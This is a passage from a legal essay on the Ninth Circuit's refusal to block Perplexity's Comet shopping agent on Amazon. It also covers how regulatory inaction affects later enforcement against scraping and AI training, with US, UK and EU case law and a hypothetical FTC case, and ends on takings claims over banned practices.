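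The judges avoided that result by distinguishing *Power Ventures*, where the court had concentrated on authorization and assumed that Power itself had accessed Facebook's servers. They accepted that the Assistant did more than the browser extension in another case, which passively collected data Facebook had already sent to users. The decisive fact was that only the user's computer communicated with Amazon.

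Smith also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity had entered Amazon's computers illegally, the customers who sent it there might have committed a crime by helping. The judges doubted that Congress intended that.

Amazon's claim under California's computer crime law failed for the same reason, but the ruling is less convincing on this point. The state law also covers anyone who causes a computer to be accessed, and a company whose servers choose the clicks is arguably doing that. The judges acknowledged that the state law defines access more broadly, but still treated the user as the one responsible.

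### Consumer choice and a "nascent technology"

In rejecting Amazon's bid to block Perplexity, the appeals court wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user* (2026) shows that this sentence comes from the court's analysis of the public interest. Judges deciding on a preliminary injunction also consider who is likely to win, whether the claimant will otherwise suffer irreparable harm, and the balance of hardships. The court had already decided that Perplexity's conduct was probably legal, and it saw no public benefit in forbidding it. It did not hold that consumer choice makes access lawful.

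The sentence is also nearly the opposite of a reliance argument. Smith thought the technology deserved room because it was new, and he did not say that people had come to depend on it. But lawyers will quote the sentence for years, probably even after agents are no longer new.

The judges also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon said the Assistant made shopping worse, but the judges considered this harm abstract and expected users who chose the Assistant to blame it for any disappointment. According to HaystackID, Amazon's expert could not fully reproduce the security risks the company described. Better evidence could later change this part of the decision.

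On 18 August Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the three judges had applied the wrong standard of review and that their ruling should not "occupy the field" where there was so little case law, according to *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review* (Mealey's, 2026). The court refused on 10 September. The lawsuit continues before Judge Chesney because the appeal concerned only the injunction.

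### Protection without silence

Amazon's early protests ruled out acquiescence, and Amazon had made no promise that Perplexity could have relied on. The practice had also not had time to become established, because Comet was about four months old when Amazon sued.

Perplexity's protection came from how the judges read one word in a statute. Under *Power Ventures*, an owner's letter ended any permission users had given. Under the new ruling, the letter has no effect on a developer that, in law, never entered. Unlike a prescriptive claim, this defence does not grow stronger with time. A developer that copies Comet's design can plead it on its first day, and an owner cannot prevent it by protesting early.

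Toleration still played a part, but it came from Congress rather than Amazon. Congress passed the Act in 1986 and has not revised it for AI agents, although companies have been building them for several years. At the hearing, Judge John Hinderaker said the law was "not really built" for AI. When a criminal statute is unclear about a new practice, the rule of lenity tends to favour the people doing it, so Congress's inaction directly helped Perplexity.

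Website owners had also tolerated earlier software that acts for its user. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which fills in a shopper's address and card details at checkout. EFF warned that if a site could forbid such tools by objecting to them, it could also forbid password managers and the screen readers that blind people use. Amazon answered that the Assistant does far more than display pages, and that Perplexity itself had described it as an efficient human shopper. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the judges left that argument unsettled. But because sites have accepted autofill for decades, they have a harder time saying exactly when a browser feature becomes an intrusion.

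The result is a defence under two computer crime laws. It is based on an incomplete record and applies only in the western states that the Ninth Circuit covers. Smith wrote that "we do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". Other appeals courts need not follow the decision, and Congress could reverse it by adding a sentence to the Act.

### What Amazon can still do

Smith noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service, which can be powerful. hiQ won its appeal under the anti-hacking statute in 2022, but later that year a district judge found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and using fake profiles. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ, according to Ropes & Gray.

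However, terms of service mainly bind those who accept them, in this case Amazon's customers. Amazon could close the accounts of people who use agents, or sue them. HaystackID quotes Mike Masnick, who runs Techdirt, as predicting that platforms may pursue users much as the recording industry once pursued music fans. To use its terms against Perplexity, Amazon might have to argue that the company wrongfully induces customers to break their contracts. Wilson Sonsini lists this claim, called tortious interference, among those the ruling leaves open. Trespass is another, though Amazon would probably have to prove harm to its servers.

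A website owner could also bring a circumvention claim like the one Ziff Davis brought against OpenAI. Unlike robots.txt, a login page may well be a real barrier, but the customer who sends an agent through it has a valid password.

Some questions under the anti-hacking statute also remain undecided. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out that the judges did not need to consider whether Perplexity lacked authorization or whether Amazon had proved enough loss. They also did not rule on a separate fraud provision, which Amazon had not pressed on appeal.

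Amazon can block agents, as it did with Meta's Muse. If a legislature gave developers a right of entry, site owners might claim that it had taken their property. But a block works only if the site can recognise the agent. The judges did not decide whether Comet was wrong to present itself as Chrome, because their finding that Perplexity was not the one gaining access made the question irrelevant. Unlike a landowner who fences out walkers he has seen, Amazon has to find the agents among hundreds of millions of ordinary shoppers, and the anti-hacking ruling does not require agents to identify themselves.

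### Agents on the developer's own servers

The ruling may not protect an agent whose browser runs in the developer's data centre, as it did with OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025. The user typed a request, and a browser on OpenAI's computers opened the shop's website and carried it out. If Amazon sued over such an agent, it could point to the developer's own machines exchanging data with Amazon's, a fact missing in Perplexity's case. The developer could still argue that the user was in charge, but the case would be much closer to *Power Ventures*. The law firms Cooley and Wilson Sonsini both warn that designs like this carry greater legal risk.

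Who controls an agent might matter as well as where it runs. ZwillGen notes that the judges declined to say whether a developer with more control over its agent could itself be gaining access. An agent told to "keep the house stocked" makes many more decisions without the user than one told to find a charger, even if both run on the user's laptop. At some point, it becomes hard to describe the user as the person making each visit.

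Miller (2026), in *Amazon loss in US Perplexity AI case could rewrite rules*, expects the ruling to encourage developers to build agents that run through users' browsers and devices. Site owners can fairly easily spot and block requests from a data centre, but an agent on a customer's laptop uses the customer's own internet connection and looks much like the customer. The law therefore favours the design that is harder to block. Users benefit somewhat because their passwords can stay on their own devices, though Comet still sends screenshots elsewhere.

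### User choice and the owner's control

Civil liberties groups supported Perplexity because they feared for other users of automation. In *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), the ACLU and the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech centre at Columbia University, argued that a service acting with a user's consent "stands in the user's shoes". Much research on large platforms works this way. For the Citizen Browser Project, volunteers installed a browser that showed researchers what Facebook and YouTube were recommending to the volunteers. Meta threatened legal action against a similar project at New York University that collected political advertisements. If a platform could make using such a tool a computer crime by sending a letter, the ACLU argued, it could choose who was allowed to investigate it.

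The fear of lawsuits already affects research. The ACLU cites a survey of 167 academics and researchers, which found that they had dropped, delayed or redirected more than 100 studies of the social network X. More than half of those interviewed mentioned the risk that X would sue. EFF notes that in 2016 ProPublica's journalists used software to simulate an Amazon shopper and found that the site was hiding the best deals from many customers.

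EFF also argued that the largest retailer has an obvious commercial reason to dislike agents, because they can compare prices across many shops in a moment. Atkins (2026) reports in *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* that Perplexity was blunter, saying Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" people with advertisements.

Amazon's complaints about cost and control are real too. EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites* reports that Amazon said it has to filter out AI-generated ad views before it bills advertisers. Amazon also loses control over how customers see the shop, including which products appear first. These complaints are partly self-interested, but a physical shop may also refuse to serve a customer's hired buyer. Amazon's security objection is stronger. Order histories and addresses captured in screenshots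 go to a company that Amazon has not vetted, and customers who lose money to a hacked agent will probably ask Amazon for a refund. Banks made much the same complaint about budgeting apps that logged in with customers' passwords.

The research argument is a good reason to read a criminal statute narrowly. It is a weaker reason to give commercial agents general protection, because it concerns journalists and academics, whom Congress could protect separately. The Knight Institute has itself proposed a statutory safe harbour for research that respects privacy. Amazon's security argument would support rules on how agents identify themselves and handle data, but not making it a crime to shop with one.

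In comments added to McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, law professor Eric Goldman saw no easy answer. Amazon had made its wishes perfectly clear, and he asked why the law should not back them. But he expected that if it did, site owners would claim too much and ordinary people would have to check whether they had permission to visit each site.

### Ten million accounts

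People are adopting agents quickly. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on 21 October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts in a month and a half, or more than 200,000 a day (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, 2026). Amazon had blocked Muse in September, so many people evidently want an agent even if it cannot shop there. However, the figure is for accounts, and some of their owners may have tried Muse once and then stopped using it.

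None of this can explain the August ruling, which came before Muse and rested on Comet's design, but adoption does affect Amazon's remaining remedies. In November 2025 Amazon could concentrate on one start-up. If its main legal remedy is now its contract with its own customers, enforcing that contract means confronting the people it wants to sell to, and more of them are using agents every month. Amazon lost almost nothing by shutting out an agent that few people had heard of, but the same block in 2027 might send a noticeable number of shoppers to a competitor that lets their agents in.

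## What a regulator loses by not enforcing

A regulator that leaves scraping or AI agents alone is in a better position than an owner who does, because judges are reluctant to let officials give away public powers by doing nothing. But waiting still limits how the regulator can act later, and occasionally a court rules against it because the court takes its long silence as a sign that the power never existed.

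### Bad advice and dormant powers

Charles Richmond, a welder for the US Navy, retired because of poor eyesight and drove a school bus while drawing a disability annuity. In 1986 he had a chance to work overtime, so he asked a Navy personnel specialist how much he could earn without losing the annuity. The specialist described the old rule, which Congress had changed four years earlier, and gave him an official form with the same mistake. Richmond earned $19,936, which was over the limit, and lost six months of payments worth $3,993.

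Between private parties, this would be a promising case of estoppel. Richmond lost in *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990) because the Supreme Court held that only Congress, and not an official's mistake, can authorise payments from the Treasury. The Court noted that it had reversed every finding of estoppel against the government it had reviewed, but it declined to rule estoppel out for all cases, so lawyers still argue it. *209. Estoppel*, an entry in an archived Department of Justice manual for its litigators, gives the working rule that the government may enforce public laws even when this causes hardship to people who relied on the government.

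If wrong advice in writing does not bind the government, silence should bind it even less. When the FTC demanded extra reports from salt producers on whether they were obeying one of its orders, they objected that it had never used its powers in this way. In the Supreme Court's *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), Justice Jackson wrote of such powers that "if granted, they are not lost by being allowed to lie dormant". An agency may leave a power unused because it is short of money or has more urgent work. Jackson added that an agency cannot gain a power it never had by exercising it unchallenged, so prescription does not help the government either.

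Outsiders usually cannot force an agency to act either. Prisoners on death row asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to stop states from using drugs for lethal injection, a use it had never approved, and the FDA declined. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review a decision not to enforce. The Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review of Actions Legally Committed to an Agency’s Discretion* explains that this presumption can be overcome if Congress has written guidelines for the agency to follow. But a blogger who asks the FTC to act against a scraper and gets no response will normally have no case. An agency's inaction can therefore last for decades without a court considering whether it makes sense.

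### Changing a position

Courts do review what an agency does when it acts after a period of silence. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, they set aside federal agency decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious", which in practice means badly reasoned. A decision that reverses an earlier position without explanation fails this test.

From the 1970s, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) did not punish broadcasters for isolated swear words. It changed its policy in 2004 and later held that Fox had broken the indecency rules when Cher and Nicole Richie swore at two live award shows. The Supreme Court upheld the change by five votes to four in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009). Justice Scalia wrote that an agency must show that it knows it is changing course and give good reasons, but does not have to prove its new policy better than the old one. It must explain more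 fully if the old policy rested on facts the agency now disputes, or if people have seriously relied on that policy.

The Labor Department failed this test in *Encino Motorcars v. Navarro* (2016). Since 1978 it had accepted that car dealers owed no overtime to service advisors, the employees who greet customers and sell them repairs. In 2011 it reversed that position by regulation and barely explained why. Dealers had built their pay plans around the old view for decades, so the department needed to explain the change more fully, and the Supreme Court held that the regulation deserved no weight.

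Both rulings allow an agency to change its position but set out what it must put in writing when it does. The written explanation takes more work the more people have come to depend on the old position.

### A programme that conferred no right

In June 2012 Janet Napolitano, the US Secretary of Homeland Security, announced that her department would stop trying to deport certain immigrants who had come to the country unlawfully as children. Under Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA), they could apply for a renewable two-year period of forbearance. Those accepted could also work legally and receive some federal benefits.

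DACA was about as clearly revocable as an official could make a permission. Napolitano's memo, as the Center for Immigration Studies' *SCOTUS Strikes Down DACA Rescission* quotes it, "confers no substantive right, immigration status or pathway to citizenship", because only Congress could grant these. The department also stated that it could end anyone's deferral at any time.

Some 700,000 people took it up. They enrolled in degree courses, started careers and businesses, bought houses and had children.

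In 2014 the department tried to extend the same treatment to millions of parents of citizens and lawful residents. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against that later programme, mainly because of the benefits attached to it. On 4 September 2017 Attorney General Jeff Sessions advised the department that DACA had the same defects. The next day Elaine Duke, the acting secretary, announced DACA's end in a short memo that relied on his advice.

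Universities, states and DACA recipients sued. The government argued that *Chaney* barred courts from reviewing the decision to end DACA, since DACA was only a policy of not enforcing the law. The Supreme Court disagreed in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). Chief Justice Roberts, writing for a majority of five, said the department had done more than decline to enforce the law, because it had set up a system for deciding individual applications and made successful applicants eligible for benefits.

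The majority found two faults in Duke's decision. She never considered ending only the benefits and keeping the forbearance, although the Fifth Circuit had objected chiefly to the benefits. She also ignored what people stood to lose. The government replied that nobody could have relied on a two-year grant that expressly conferred no rights. Roberts accepted that these disclaimers might weaken the reliance, but knew of no authority that they eliminated it. According to the Center for Immigration Studies' *SCOTUS Explains How to End Biden's Immigration Programs*, which is critical of the ruling, he required the department to assess whether there were reliance interests and whether they were significant, and to weigh them against its other concerns.

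Duke's successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, had addressed reliance in a second memo in 2018 and found that other considerations outweighed it. The majority refused to consider this, because an agency must defend a decision on the reasons it gave at the time. The department could have ended DACA by making a new decision with a better explanation, but it had not managed to do so by January 2021, when a new administration took office and kept the programme.

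*(Chief Justice) Roberts' Rules of Reliance*, from the Center for Immigration Studies, notes that all parties agreed the department had the power to end DACA. They disagreed only about procedure. The duty to weigh reliance was a modest entitlement, but it mattered a great deal to DACA's recipients because it kept the government from carrying out its decision for more than three years.

Justice Thomas objected in dissent that the department had warned everyone from the start that it could end deferrals at its discretion. He also thought that DACA was unlawful, and that an agency should not have to weigh reliance on an unlawful programme before stopping it. The majority did not decide whether DACA was lawful. A Hoover Institution essay (2020) raised a different worry, that officials who dislike a statute might announce that they will not enforce it, knowing that their successors would struggle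 to reverse the policy. It predicted that *Regents* would be a one-off, shaped by an election year.

Later case law has borne out part of that expectation. In 2016 the FDA brought e-cigarettes under a statute that required its approval before sale, but it delayed enforcement for products already on the market and gave manufacturers until September 2020 to apply. The FDA rejected applications from two makers of flavoured liquids, who complained that it had changed its standards along the way.

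In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025), the Supreme Court said that judges in such disputes ask whether the agency changed an existing policy and, if it did, whether it showed awareness of the change and offered good reasons. The Court ruled unanimously against the companies on this point, partly because the FDA's earlier guidance had been largely noncommittal. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Upholds FDA’s Denial Of Marketing Authorization For Flavored E-Cigarettes* (2025) quotes a sentence from Justice Alito's opinion that matters more for AI companies. "[A] belief about how an agency is likely to exercise its enforcement discretion", he wrote, is not a serious reliance interest.

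The two cases differ in what the government had done. Each DACA recipient held a dated decision from the department, while the e-cigarette makers could only predict what the FDA would do, even though it had openly postponed enforcement. A company that has scraped for years because no regulator objected has a weaker claim than the e-cigarette makers, since no agency has even announced a delay.

This is the opposite of land law, where an owner who gives written permission is safer than one who stays silent. An agency that formally announces its leniency takes on a duty to explain itself later, which a silent agency mostly avoids. Officials who think silence keeps their options open are therefore right about this test, but wrong about two other problems that careful explanation cannot fully fix.

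### Unfair surprise

Drug companies employ representatives who visit doctors and encourage them to prescribe the companies' products. For decades the companies paid these representatives no overtime, treating them as outside salesmen, whom federal law exempts. The Labor Department did nothing about it until 2009, when it began filing briefs in support of representatives who had sued their employers.

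The Supreme Court considered the Department's new view in *Christopher v. SmithKline Beecham* (2012), a claim for back pay by two former representatives. At the time, courts usually deferred to an agency's reading of its own regulations. Justice Alito refused to do so because companies might have to pay enormous sums for conduct they had no reason to think unlawful. The industry had about 90,000 representatives, and their work was well known. "Other than acquiescence, no explanation for the DOL's inaction is plausible," he wrote. The company won five to four, although the dissenters also gave the Department's latest position no special weight.

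By acquiescing, the Department lost its influence over how its rules were interpreted in a dispute about past conduct, but it could still write a clearer regulation for the future.

Broadcasters won a stronger version of the same protection a few days later in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012). The Supreme Court had already approved the FCC's policy change on stray swear words, but it threw out the sanctions because the broadcasts took place before the FCC announced the new policy. ABC avoided penalties of more than $1.2 million for showing a few seconds of nudity in a 2003 police drama. Because this protection comes from the Constitution's guarantee of due process, an agency cannot overcome it by weighing the interests involved in a memo.

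Fair notice is a defence against punishment, so how far it protects a company depends on how much the remedy penalises past conduct. An order to stop copying from next month itself gives notice, but a regulator that fines a company for every page it copied since 2019 has to show that the company could have known it was breaking the rules. An order to delete a model trained in 2023 is harder to classify, because the company holds the model today but would lose it because of how it was trained, and companies will argue that this is a penalty.

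An agency can avoid much of this trouble with little effort by stating its view early, even if it sues no one. If the Labor Department had published a paragraph about drug representatives in 1990, Alito would have lost his best argument.

### When disuse becomes evidence

In the early twentieth century, some American candy makers sold "break and take" packages, in which chance determined how much the buyer got. The FTC stopped about 120 companies from selling them across state lines. It then tried to stop Bunte Brothers, an Illinois company, from selling them within Illinois, arguing that these sales harmed out-of-state competitors who had to obey the ban.

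The FTC lost *Federal Trade Commission v. Bunte Brothers, Inc* (1941) in the Supreme Court mainly because its statute covered unfair methods of competition "in commerce", meaning commerce between states. Justice Frankfurter added that the agency had gone a quarter of a century without claiming power over sales within a state. He wrote that a power Congress had granted could not "evaporate" through disuse, but that disuse was evidence of whether Congress had granted it. The FTC had also asked Congress in 1935 for express authority over practices "affecting" commerce, and Congress had not granted it.

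Justice Douglas dissented, noting that the FTC had made a similar claim in 1921 and that agencies put off using their powers for many practical reasons. In his view, a request for clearer wording showed only that someone doubted the existing wording. Congress added the words "or affecting" to the FTC's statute in 1975.

*Bunte* and *Morton Salt* both concern the FTC, and they are consistent. In *Morton Salt*, Jackson accepted that long disuse might call for close scrutiny of whether a power exists, but concluded that the agency had the power to ask for the reports. Disuse can therefore defeat a claim to a doubtful power, but not to one that is clear from the statute. Regulators facing a new technology usually have to rely on old, general statutes, so their powers over it are often doubtful.

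The argument has become more dangerous to agencies since 2000. In *FDA v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down the FDA's attempt to regulate cigarettes as devices for delivering nicotine, a drug. Since 1914, the agency and its predecessor had maintained that they had no authority over tobacco unless the seller made medical claims for it. Congress had relied on this and passed six tobacco statutes since 1965. The Court concluded, by five votes to four, that Congress had not given the FDA authority over so large an industry so indirectly. The FDA gained that authority only in 2009, when Congress passed the statute the agency later applied to e-cigarettes.

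This reasoning became known as the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it decides matters of great economic or political importance. In *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014), the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) reading of an old permit programme would have raised construction permits for polluting plants from about 800 a year to nearly 82,000. Justice Scalia wrote that courts should be sceptical when an agency discovers an "unheralded power" in a long-standing statute.

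In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the EPA claimed the authority to move electricity generation away from coal under a section of the Clean Air Act that it had used only a few times since 1970, and always to make individual plants run more cleanly. The Supreme Court ruled against it, six to three.

*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended a forty-year-old rule that courts must accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Courts must now decide for themselves what the statute means, though they may still give weight to the agency's view, especially if it adopted that view soon after the statute passed and has kept to it. An agency that never took a position has no consistent view for courts to weigh, and one that reverses itself after twenty years can expect judges to prefer its earlier reading.

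The most recent ruling, *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), concerned a president instead of an agency. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president "regulate" imports during an emergency, and in 2025 President Trump used it to put tariffs on goods from almost every country. Six Supreme Court justices held that the Act does not authorise tariffs. For nearly half a century, presidents had regularly invoked it to freeze assets or forbid trade, and none had found a tariff power in it. Chief Justice Roberts called this "strong evidence that it does not exist", and cited *Bunte*.

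Only three of the six also relied on the major questions doctrine. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough, but they joined the part of the opinion about disuse. A regulator therefore cannot assume that the argument from disuse appeals only to judges who want to limit the government.

The inference has a weakness, since every power is unused until its first use. An agency that watched a new industry for ten years before acting may just have been careful, and courts that treat its patience as an admission encourage agencies to act before they understand the problem. Companies made a version of the disuse argument against the FDA over laboratory tests that it had long left alone. But disuse alone did not decide any of these cases. The text of the statute, the scale of the claim or what Congress had done in the meantime also counted against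 the government.

### Expectations in Britain and the EU

American courts mostly consider whether an agency explained its decision, while British and EU courts consider whether the authority created a legitimate expectation. British courts will sometimes require the authority to honour that expectation.

Pamela Coughlan was severely disabled in a road accident in 1971. In 1993 her health authority persuaded her and a few other patients to move to a new home, Mardon House, by promising that they could live there as long as they chose. Five years later the authority decided to close the home to save money. The Court of Appeal in London ruled against the authority in *R v North and East Devon Health Authority, ex parte Coughlan* (1999). The court held that breaking such a clear promise to so few people, about something so important to them, was unfair enough to be an abuse of power, and that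 saving money did not justify it.

In most cases the protection is weaker, and the authority may only have to take its earlier policy into account or consult people before changing it. There must also have been a promise, and English judges have long required a clear and unqualified statement before holding a public body to it.

Silence alone can hardly meet that requirement, but a settled practice sometimes can. In a 2011 case about tax residence, several wealthy taxpayers argued that the British tax authority had for years treated people like them as living abroad and could not suddenly become stricter. The UK Supreme Court accepted that a practice might create an expectation, but only if it was "so unambiguous, so widespread, so well-established and so well-recognised" that it amounted to a commitment. The taxpayers could not show such a practice.

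In 2024 Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, took the view that developers could lawfully train models on scraped personal data if they met certain conditions. A company that met those conditions could reasonably complain if the regulator later fined it for the same conduct, but a company that never checked whether it met them could not.

The EU Court of Justice protects an expectation only if an authority with the power to do so has given precise, unconditional and consistent assurances. It does not protect expectations that go against clear EU law. In *Krücken* (1988), it held that a national authority that breaks EU law cannot by its conduct entitle a trader to keep benefiting from the breach.

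Austrian freight companies fixed prices together for years. An Austrian court had approved their arrangement as a minor cartel in 1996, and their lawyers had advised them that it was legal. In *Bundeswettbewerbsbehörde v Schenker* (2013), the EU Court of Justice held that neither fact protected them from a fine if the arrangement broke EU competition law. If a court's approval does not protect a company, a regulator's inaction will not either.

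In *Regents*, the American department had to weigh people's reliance on a programme that might have been unlawful, whereas under EU law the unlawfulness would usually have ruled out any claim based on reliance. European data protection authorities therefore lose little by not enforcing the law against scrapers. The Dutch authority, for example, considers scraping personal data almost always illegal, so a company can hardly claim to have relied on the authority's failure to fine it. The European rule is harsh on companies that were honestly unsure what the law required, but an authority can take that into account when it sets the size of a fine.

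### The FTC and scraping in 2028

Suppose the FTC says nothing about scraping until March 2028, when it brings a case against an AI company. The company's crawlers have copied public web pages since 2019, including forum posts, family blogs and staff directories. Its chatbot sometimes gives a private person's home address and medical history to anyone who asks. The FTC calls collecting such details unfair. It orders the company to stop and to delete both the details it holds and the models it trained on them.

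Since 1994, the FTC's statute has defined an unfair practice as one that causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Solove and Hartzog think scraping could meet this definition, though a company accused on that basis could dispute it on several grounds.

Defendants may first argue that the FTC cannot object now because it tolerated the practice for nine years. This argument would fail, given the Supreme Court's record on estoppel and its decision in United States v. Morton Salt Co. (1950), where it said that the FTC does not lose its powers by leaving them unused.

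The company would then argue that the FTC had changed its position without weighing what the company invested. Under *Wages and White Lion*, judges would first ask what the old position was. If the FTC has said nothing, it had no old position, and the company's belief that nobody would enforce the law is not a serious reliance interest. The answer could change if the company finds a 2024 staff guide telling businesses they may freely use public web pages. One such sentence would help the company more than the nine years of silence, because the FTC would have to acknowledge it and explain why it no longer held that view.

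Fair notice would matter more, but the FTC's limited powers would help it. The agency generally cannot fine a company for a first breach of the ban on unfair practices, and in 2021 the Supreme Court took away its usual way of getting money back for consumers through the courts. An order to stop collecting addresses and medical details would not punish a company for what it had already done. Courts have also been unsympathetic to claims that the statute is too vague. When hackers stole the card details of more than 600,000 Wyndham hotel guests, the company argued that the FTC had never told it what security it needed. A federal appeals court rejected this in 2015 because the statute's test gave companies enough warning.

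Ordering deletion of the models is riskier. The FTC has obtained this remedy before. In 2021, for instance, Everalbum, a photo app that had trained facial recognition on its users' pictures, agreed to it in a settlement. But a judge who saw deletion as a penalty for training that nobody had called unlawful in 2023 might well strike it out. The order must also be specific. In 2018 another appeals court threw out an FTC order that required a medical laboratory, LabMD, to run a reasonable security programme, because it was unclear what would breach it.

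The hardest challenge for the FTC would be the argument that Congress never gave it power over AI training. The company would cite *Learning Resources* and *Brown & Williamson*, and stress how much of the economy now depends on models trained on scraped pages. The FTC has good answers if its case is narrow. It has used the unfairness power against careless handling of personal data since 2005, so the power is not dormant. It could not have used that power against chatbots before they existed, and a delay of a few years is short compared with the eight decades the FDA waited before trying to regulate tobacco. In *Bunte*, Frankfurter himself described unfair competition as a flexible concept that Congress expected to evolve.

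Those answers would not support an order forbidding training on any public web page without its owner's consent. Such an order would use a general word in an old statute to reorganise a whole industry, much as the EPA tried to do with electricity, and I expect most courts would reject it. *Bunte* also shows the risk of asking Congress for express authority. If the FTC asks for authority over scraping in 2027 and Congress refuses, the company will quote the request in court.

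The long wait would hurt the FTC's case most on the question of unfairness, where it must show that the injury outweighs the benefits to consumers and competition. In 2023 it could have weighed the injury against the benefits of a novelty, but by 2028 it would have to weigh it against the benefits of a product that millions of people use for work and study. Users' reliance would matter even if no judge mentioned it, because the statute requires the FTC to account for those benefits. The FTC's best reply would be that consumers would keep almost all of them if companies removed addresses and medical details from their training data.

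An industry-wide rule would take longer than a single case, but the spread of scraping would make one requirement easier to meet. The FTC may propose a rule against an unfair practice only if it has reason to believe the practice is prevalent, and by 2028 scraping clearly would be.

To survive these challenges, the FTC would need to assemble a record before it acted. The record should contain evidence that the chatbot harmed people and that they could not have protected themselves, since most never knew about the scraping. The FTC should list everything it or its staff had ever published on the subject and explain any departure from it. It should estimate what compliance would cost companies and users, including small archives and researchers, even if it believes that none of them had a right to rely on its silence. Duke lost *Regents* partly by overlooking a milder option, so the FTC should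 also consider letting the company keep its existing models if it filters their answers, and give its reasons if it rejects that. All of this has to be in the decision itself, since a court will not accept reasons that the agency comes up with after the company has sued.

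## Compensation claims when a tolerated practice is banned

An agency may have to pay for a ban even if its explanation for the ban survives every challenge. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution provides that private property shall not "be taken for public use, without just compensation". If a ban amounts to a taking, the government can keep the ban in place but must compensate the owners for their losses.

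Judges once applied the Takings Clause only when a government seized or occupied property, for instance by flooding a farm behind a dam. In 1922 the Supreme Court extended it to rules that go "too far". Pennsylvania had forbidden coal mining that made houses sink, and a company that had sold the surface of some land but kept the coal underneath could no longer mine it profitably. The Court held that this was a taking, and judges have since had to decide which other rules go too far.

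### Grand Central and the three factors

The usual test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Penn Central Transportation Company v. City of New York* (1978). The owner of Grand Central Terminal wanted to build an office tower of more than fifty storeys above it, and a developer had agreed to pay at least $3 million a year for the space. The city had made the station a landmark, and its landmarks commission refused permission. Justice Brennan conceded that the Court had no formula for such cases. He looked at the rule's economic impact, how far it interfered with "distinct investment-backed expectations", and the character of the government's action. He considered a physical invasion more likely to be a taking than a programme that shares out burdens for the common good.

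The owner lost by six votes to three. It could go on running the station as it had since 1913, earn a reasonable return, and transfer its unused building rights to nearby plots.

In its comments on copyright, a16z borrowed the phrase "investment-backed expectations" from this test. The phrase fits badly there because the test protects people against restrictions on property they own, and AI companies do not own the articles they copy.

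Long use does not guarantee payment either. Brennan listed several lawful uses of land that governments had stopped without paying for the loss. A Los Angeles brickmaker had to stop in 1915 because houses had spread around his yard, and he said the land's value fell from $800,000 to $60,000. In 1958, the town of Hempstead, New York, banned digging below the water table on a site where a company had dug sand and gravel since 1927. Virginia made landowners cut down ornamental cedars that carried a disease fatal to nearby apple trees, and paid only for the felling.

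### What Monsanto could expect

Anyone who wants to sell a pesticide in the United States must register it and submit safety data. In 1978 Congress allowed the EPA to publish much of the data companies had submitted, and to rely on it when assessing rivals' applications. Monsanto, which had spent more than $23.6 million producing such data, sued. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that trade secrets are property, and treated Monsanto's data differently depending on when the company had submitted it.

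Before 22 October 1972, the pesticide statute did not specify what officials could do with the data. A separate law made it a crime for them to disclose trade secrets without authority, and no law gave the EPA that authority. Justice Blackmun held that this still did not guarantee secrecy. "Absent an express promise", Monsanto had no reasonable expectation of secrecy, because the government had taken no position on disclosure and might well favour it once it considered the question.

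From that date until 30 September 1978, companies could mark data as trade secrets, and the statute barred the EPA from publishing those secrets or using them to assess a rival's product. This explicit guarantee did create a reasonable expectation, so breaking it would be a taking unless Monsanto received fair payment. After September 1978 the statute set out new terms, and Monsanto had no claim for that period either because it kept submitting data under them.

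Blackmun gave weight to the pesticide industry's long history of heavy regulation. Justice O'Connor, in a partial dissent that the O'Connor Institute reproduces, found this puzzling because Congress had not deregulated pesticides in 1972. If heavy regulation made the expectation unreasonable before that year, it should also have done so afterwards. The majority's result makes more sense if the promise alone was decisive.

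An AI company that has scraped for years while the regulator stayed silent is in Monsanto's position before 1972, or a slightly worse one, since Monsanto could at least point to a criminal statute. Silence is the cheaper course for a government that may face compensation claims, as it was for the FDA with e-cigarettes.

The Court also counted custom against Monsanto, mentioning evidence that officials had commonly used one company's data to assess another's product and that the industry knew it. If Congress declared AI training lawful and publishers claimed this was a taking, government lawyers could likewise argue that the practice was common and known to publishers who put pages online after 2023.

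xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has already brought a takings claim over training data. California requires developers to publish a general description of the datasets behind their models, and xAI says this forces it to give away trade secrets. According to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), a federal judge found in March that the claim was unlikely to succeed as pleaded, because xAI had described its secrets too abstractly. xAI appealed. On 18 November it asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse the judge, and the court had not published a decision by 28 November, as Popular AI (2026) reports in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

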